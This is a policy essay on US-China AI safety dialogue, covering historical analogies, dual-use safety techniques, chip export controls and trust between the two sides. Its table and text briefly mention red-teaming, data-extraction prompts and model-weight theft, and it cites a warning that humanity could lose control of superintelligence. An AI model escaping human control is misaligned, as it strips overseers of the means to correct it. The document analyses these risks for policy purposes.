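Desmond Tutu, the Anglican bishop who had just won the Nobel Peace Prize, told Congress in December 1984 that Reagan's collaboration with apartheid was "immoral, evil and totally un-Christian". In October 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions, including a ban on new investment. Crocker had one large success, a 1988 agreement he brokered under which South Africa gave up Namibia and Cuban troops left Angola. Apartheid ended only in the 1990s, and historians still argue over how much sanctions contributed compared with the revolt, a debt crisis and the end of the Cold War.

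The Helsinki Final Act looked like a worse bargain for the West when 35 states signed it in August 1975 than it did later. Moscow got recognition of Europe's post-war borders in return for a promise to respect human rights, which few people expected it to keep. The Wall Street Journal urged President Gerald Ford not to attend the signing, and Ronald Reagan said all Americans should oppose the agreement.

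Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to record violations, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the agreement in Charter 77. The signatories had also agreed to hold review conferences, where Western diplomats raised the cases of prisoners. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights promises helped to bring down communist rule. His evidence that dissidents used the agreement is strong, but the agreement's effect on governments is harder to establish. Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, arrests had destroyed the Moscow group by 1982, and the major changes came only under Gorbachev.

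The Helsinki Accords gave critics inside the Soviet bloc a published promise to quote and a series of conferences where foreigners would repeat their complaints. Constructive engagement offered black South Africans nothing comparable, and many of their leaders thought it put Washington on the South African government's side.

The US-China dialogue is closer in form to Crocker's policy than to Helsinki, since officials meet in private and the presidents' understanding on military AI is unwritten. Its aim is narrower than Crocker's. He said his policy would help to reform apartheid, whereas Bessent has not claimed that AI talks will change how China polices Xinjiang. The lesson of Helsinki is to publish what the two sides agree on, but a published text on human control of AI would do little for Chinese dissidents unless it also covered surveillance.

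### What a safety discussion can give away

The objection about leaks is that methods for making AI safer often also make it more capable, that China would not soon discover them on its own, and that the help to China would outweigh the gain in safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples of the overlap. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same technique can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also be used to teach it to hack. Research into how models work internally, meant to help check their safety, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to companies short of chips.

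RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. Many of the methods, including training on human ratings, are already public, so officials can reveal only what companies have not published.

Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should probably want even an adversary to have a technique that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If "safer" means fewer accidents per use, ten such techniques would together cut the accident rate by about 94% and make the model about 22% more capable. In practice, nobody can measure either quantity that precisely.

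The calculation also assumes that people use the safer model no more than before. If a technique cuts accidents per use by 25% and an army responds by using the model a third more often, the number of accidents stays the same. RAND reports that American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the locks with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness with better locks. Chinese officials make much the same argument when they compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage drivers to take more risks.

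US nuclear cooperation with China carried political risks as well as the risk of leaks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs and named contacts with American scientists among China's sources of information. The laboratories' joint work ended, although guarding nuclear material does not require discussing warhead designs. A spying scandal at an AI company could end safety talks in the same way.

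The table sorts possible topics by what the other side might gain.

| Topic | What the rival might gain | Where opinion stands |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, red lines, incident reporting | Few technical details | RAND considers these the safer topics, and thinks Americans could learn from China's reporting rules |
| How to organise a "red team" that tries to make a model misbehave | General skill in finding weaknesses | Singer would share this; RAND is warier of technical topics |
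| Prompts that extract sensitive data, or specialist biology knowledge | Direct help with misuse | Singer would withhold both |
| Ways to verify an agreement | Some details of chips and data centres | Among the more promising areas for joint research |
| Protection of model weights | Better defence against spies, and knowledge of the other side's defences | Disputed |
| Research into models' inner workings | More efficient designs | RAND sees a risk, though researchers publish much of this work |

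*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four kinds of research by whether they would advance capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It favours work on verification and shared protocols.

Protecting model weights does not make a model more capable. If criminals stole a Chinese model that could help design a pathogen, Americans would be in danger too, which is a good reason to help China guard it. But better Chinese security would also keep out American intelligence agencies, and an American expert who explained his company's defences would be telling a likely thief how they work. Officials could share only what is already public, such as the list of 38 ways to steal weights that Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. Better security would not help with the many Chinese models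 whose weights anyone can download.

### Time for the side that is behind

Chris McGuire worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. According to Domino Theory, he thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

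The talks give China time in this way only if they cause Washington to hold back while Chinese companies keep working. The companies have certainly kept working, but there is little evidence that the AI talks have restrained Washington. It mostly avoided new technology restrictions for about a year. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) attributes this to a tacit understanding that China would keep supplying critical minerals in return. American factories needed the minerals, so Washington would probably have held back without any AI dialogue.

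Anthropic argues that a large American lead is good for safety. In a memo described by Domino Theory, the company says that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the 2016 race model supports its reasoning, because in that model a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions. The real leader would still have to choose to use its lead that way. Paul Triolo objects that publicly blaming China's progress on loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks on safety harder.

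### Would an agreement make people relax?

In August 1963, when the Senate was considering the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned of "euphoria" in the West. The chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground, funded its weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The country met these conditions and carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

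Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how fear of nuclear war and protest against it faded after 1963, although the arms race continued. He gives several causes, including the Vietnam War, which took up activists' attention, and the impression that the 1963 test ban treaty had reduced the danger.

The AI talks have not visibly had this effect. On 22 November, three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A more likely danger is that officials will cite the dialogue as a reason not to regulate at home. That would be a serious loss if, as Sheehan expects, the most important safety decisions are made within each country. The Joint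 Chiefs' conditions suggest a remedy in pairing any agreement with domestic measures, such as funding for government tests of new models.

### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. The United States might license Nvidia's B30A, which is more advanced than the H200 it already lets China buy. In return, China might require tests for dangerous abilities before models are released, stop companies from publishing the weights of models that fail, or accept inspectors.

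Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wants Washington to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. His colleague Sheehan argues that a safety promise made in exchange for concessions would not work, because AI safety is a complicated, changing problem and people who work on it only as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. If that is all Chinese officials want to offer, he writes, the Americans should walk away. Brookings similarly recommends exchanging information about risks without trading concessions, and keeping any talks on export controls separate. Such a deal would also be lopsided, because the United States cannot take back a chip once China has it, while China could stop its safety work at any time.

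The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued in an interview with The Wire China that export controls have failed and that Washington should seek an AI safety agreement with Beijing, as it did with Moscow on nuclear weapons. Domino Theory quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" and saying that the United States should not treat them as non-negotiable. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* is more favourable to the controls and says they have slowed China, but only postponed the inevitable. If so, they are losing value as a bargaining tool, and Washington should trade them while Beijing would still give something in return.

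The Trump administration cannot easily argue that export controls on AI chips are too important to trade for safety, because it has already sold exceptions to them. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) described as turning the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". That December Trump allowed sales of more powerful chips for a 25% share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

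But Beijing may not want the chips on offer. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. A bargain would therefore probably require better chips, which are the ones Washington is least willing to sell.

Renting chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them might make a bargain less lopsided. If the companies used chips in data centres outside China, the owners could cut off access as soon as Beijing broke its promise, whereas sold chips cannot be recalled. Renting would still not satisfy Sheehan's objection to half-hearted safety work.

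### The rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted this kind of renting. The department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

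The potential loss to China is large. The Business Times cites a forecast, made before the rule, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November, the day of the summit, as the date the rule was expected to take effect.

The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the new US chip restrictions went against the two leaders' understandings, and that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, China instead extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States, until 27 January 2027. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on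 Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explains that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027.

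These events only partly test whether safety talks can stay separate from the technology rivalry. The presidents still discussed AI, and Beijing did not publicly threaten to cancel the dialogue. But there is no public sign that the round due in November took place, and if it did not, outsiders cannot tell whether the chip dispute was the reason. Xi's interest in a calm year before the congress may have protected the talks more than any agreement to keep the two subjects apart, so Beijing could react differently to the next restriction.

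At a panel discussion before the Shenzhen summit, McGuire said that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The loose understanding on military AI reached in Shenzhen is broadly consistent with that assessment. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

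### How the talks look from Beijing

Chinese officials who suspect that safety is a cover for containment can point to what Americans have said and done. McGuire wants a larger American lead so that Washington can write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Bessent told CNBC in May that the two sides would not be having the same discussions if China were so far ahead. In late 2024, months after the Geneva talks, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

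The best American reply is that many Chinese scientists share the concern. According to a Concordia AI report cited in a Jewish World Review column, China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The column concludes that the task now is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is "not another name for holding China back". That would be easier if Washington first imposed on its own companies whatever it asks of Chinese ones. Washington is unlikely to do so, because Trump dislikes rules that might reduce the industry's value.

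The chip controls are the main evidence for the charge of bad faith. A former participant recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that in the Biden years China at first gave American proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of the controls. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries and said the rule ran counter to the two sides' consensus. American officials had also complained. Earlier that month, Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that China was shipping rare earth magnets more slowly than they expected, The Business Times reported. Because the understanding on technology and minerals was tacit, outsiders cannot judge who broke it.

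Beijing also doubts that American promises will outlive the administration that makes them. The United States has left several arms agreements after a change of president, and its AI policy has been just as unstable. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip controls in January 2025, the Trump administration never enforced them, and the November rule formally abolished them. Washington is also divided within a single administration. WilmerHale reads the Commerce Department's statement that others had written its November rule as a sign that agencies disagreed.

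Congress may soon take some decisions about AI chip controls away from the president. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked for the annual defence bill to include four measures, among them the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told The Straits Times that Democrats also intend to press for strict controls once the new Congress meets in January. If controls become law, Trump could promise to ease them but be unable to do so.

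Sheehan's answer to unreliable promises is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes the precautions it wants for its own protection and tells the other what it is doing. A change of president would then do less damage, because neither side's precautions would depend on the other's promises. But a government acting only for its own protection has no reason to accept a limit that makes sense only if its rival accepts it too. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.
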